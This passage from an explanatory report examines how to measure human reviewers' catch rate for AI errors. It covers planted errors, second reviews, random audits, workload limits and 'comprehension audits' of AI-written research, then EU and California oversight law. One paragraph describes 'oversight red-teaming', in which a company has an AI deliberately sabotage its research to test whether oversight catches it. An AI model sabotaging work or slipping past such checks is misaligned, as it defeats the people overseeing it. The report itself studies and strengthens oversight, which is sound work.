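The arithmetic works only if reviewers catch planted errors as often as natural ones. If a planted error is too obvious, reviewers look better than they are. A company that planted only the billing error from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues would have estimated its programmers' catch rate at 75%, but with only the scheduling error it would have estimated 8%. A company also can't plant types of error that nobody has thought of.

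Reviewers may also learn the pattern of planted errors. If a company plants one error each day, a reviewer who finds it early can relax until the next day. If the company reuses the same images or bugs, reviewers may recognise them without getting any better at spotting new ones. Colleagues can also warn each other about them.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. Thirty planted errors among 3,000 outputs raise the error rate that reviewers face from 1% to 2%, which gives them more reason to object. The reviewer in the theory section did best by catching 28% of errors when 1% of outputs were wrong, but would do best by catching about 40% when 2% were wrong. At that rate, the reviewer would catch about 12 of the 30 natural errors instead of eight, and make about 22 false challenges instead of nine. Permanent planting can therefore improve oversight even if nobody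 looks at the scores. A one-week test, however, will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

The effect of no longer planting errors is less clear. By the same theory, reviewers who realise that planting has stopped should go back to catching 28%. The airport trainees kept some of their improvement after the burst of threats ended, but only within one test session. Nobody has shown that such a benefit lasts for months. An organisation that wants to plant fewer errors could make the schedule irregular, so that reviewers can't tell when planting has paused.

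### Second reviews and random audits

Another way to estimate the catch rate is to have a second person review the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose the first reviewer finds 15 errors, the second finds 18, and nine are on both lists. The first reviewer caught nine of the 18 errors that the second found, so a reasonable estimate of the first reviewer's catch rate is 50%. Dividing 15 by 50% gives an estimated total of 30 errors, six of which neither reviewer found.

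This works only if the two people's mistakes are independent. Suppose neither reviewer can recognise ten of the 30 errors. The first reviewer's 15 catches then all come from the other 20, so the estimate of that reviewer's catch rate rises to about 75%, although the true rate is still 50%. In Skitka's flight simulation, two people watching the same display with the same aid did no better than one. Reviewers who both start from the AI's answer may likewise share its blind spots.

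Many European breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. In a British trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested whether the second reader should go through a batch in the opposite order, so that the two readers would not be tired for the same images. Among almost 1.2 million women at 46 centres, the readers found cancer in about 0.9% whichever order they used. The trial provides strong evidence about reading order in breast screening, but it doesn't measure what a second reader adds.

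Random deep audits take less work than reviewing everything twice. An expert spends hours on each of a few accepted outputs, rerunning the analysis or tracing every claim to its source. This can expose types of error that nobody thought to plant, but it is a weak test when errors are rare. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and reviewers catch half of those errors, about 0.5% of accepted outputs are wrong, and 300 audits will find one or two errors on average. Even if the audits find none, up to 1% of accepted outputs could be wrong, which is the error rate without review.

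Auditors can get more from the same effort by concentrating on outputs where an error would do the most harm, as long as they still check a random sample to measure trends. Errors found in audits are also good templates for the next round of planted errors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, discussed below, describes two related proposals by Chan and colleagues. In "oversight red-teaming", a company directs an AI to sabotage its own research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. In "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", staff work out how much human and automated review each known defect had received. Retrospectives need no deception, but they cover only defects that someone eventually found.

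### Limits on workload

If reviewers' attention fades over time, they should stop before it runs out. European aviation rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from the screen. The evidence for the 20-minute limit is mixed. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) found that long stints at an airport hurt detection of fake threats projected into X-ray images when bags came through quickly. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that screeners' detection held steady over an hour-long test.

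Mitchell and colleagues propose that people overseeing AI agents have enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and work in shifts that divide long or dangerous jobs among several people. They also want employers to drop output targets that punish careful review, and to prevent people who gain from an approval from reviewing it. They report no trials of these proposals. The refusal rates of Anthropic's testers, described earlier, also do not establish how many prompts are too many.

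Limiting reviewers' hours also does little if the amount of work keeps growing. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per change can handle 36 changes in six hours. If agents produce 200 a day, the company needs six reviewers or must decide which changes people will not read, such as those the AI is confident about.

### Comprehension audits

In AI research, agents may produce more code than any number of people could read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-written research understand it.

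An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the people who directed the work. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice so they have no time to cram. They spend up to about ninety minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them must be able to give an adequate answer. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

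The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a failure based on what the team understood when it approved the work. After a failure, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until the team repairs the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, and a poor result must not count against anyone in a performance review.

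If a fraction f of contributions would fail, n random audits have a chance of 1 − (1 − f)^n of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits that takes:

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of a laboratory's work were beyond its own staff, 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem. They would not measure the share precisely, and could easily miss a problem confined to one team.

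Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with an analysis of code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor rose by 183%, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a hint of reduced attention. But because the amount of code almost tripled while comments per line fell by a little more than half, a rough calculation suggests that the total number of comments rose slightly and reviewers were spreading about the same effort over far more code. Better code could also explain part of the drop, as in the study by Yu and colleagues.

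No laboratory has tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They suggest a pilot without binding penalties. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make researchers more careful, but the experiments on accountability described earlier had mixed results.

Even a reliable audit would not measure the catch rate. A programmer could explain the scheduling program's design perfectly and still miss that it merged back-to-back classes. But someone who can't explain the design is unlikely to notice when the agent has departed from it. A pilot could test whether passing the audit predicts catching errors by planting errors in the work of teams that pass and teams that fail.

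### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

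Article 14 imposes a stricter legal duty for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The duty does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty, if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

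None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

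Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) concludes that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including people's work setting. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't decide how many cases an overseer has to clear in a day. Awareness may not help much, since training on this type of error only partly protected Skitka's students.

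Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower rule for California, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the output, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used.

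The reviewer may corroborate the output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker for long idle periods because her scanner was faulty. The scanner's records would show the same idle periods, and only an interview or a look at her work would reveal the mistake. The act lists these checks as options but doesn't require them. An earlier version called for "an independent investigation" by the reviewer, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final act omits that wording.

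Enforcement is fairly light. The penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) summarises successive versions of the bill, which show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. In an enforcement case, once it is shown that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system, so employers have a reason to keep evidence of real review. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

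### Whether such duties legitimise bad systems

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that such duties can do harm. He surveyed 41 oversight policies and found that they assumed people could oversee the algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggested that they could not. A government can then justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by citing the official who makes the final decision. Vendors and agencies escape responsibility, and the public gets a false sense of security.

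*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) makes a similar case against SB 947. It cites 2019 reports that Amazon's software generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse workers. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the software, but the existence of this power didn't show whether anyone used it. The essay also uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong.

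One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. Suppose a system would wrongly dismiss 50 of every 1,000 workers it flags, and reviewers catch 40% of those mistakes, so 20 people keep their jobs. Green instead compares the reviewed system with managers working without it. If those managers would have wrongly dismissed only 20 people, and the employer adopted the system because the law seemed to make it safe, then 30 people lose their jobs unfairly instead of 20. Whether the review duty helps therefore depends on whether the employer would have used the system without that duty.

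Others reply that the problem is poor oversight, not oversight itself. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who approves everything would not qualify. They also count the work of developers who watch for declining accuracy across many cases and compliance officers who can order retraining. These people can catch a pattern of errors that no single reviewer would see, though usually too late to help the first people affected.

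Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case. The agency could gather part of the evidence by planting errors in a pilot and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 20%, the agency would have to improve the review, find another safeguard or give up the system, and it could no longer cite the reviewer's signature as protection.
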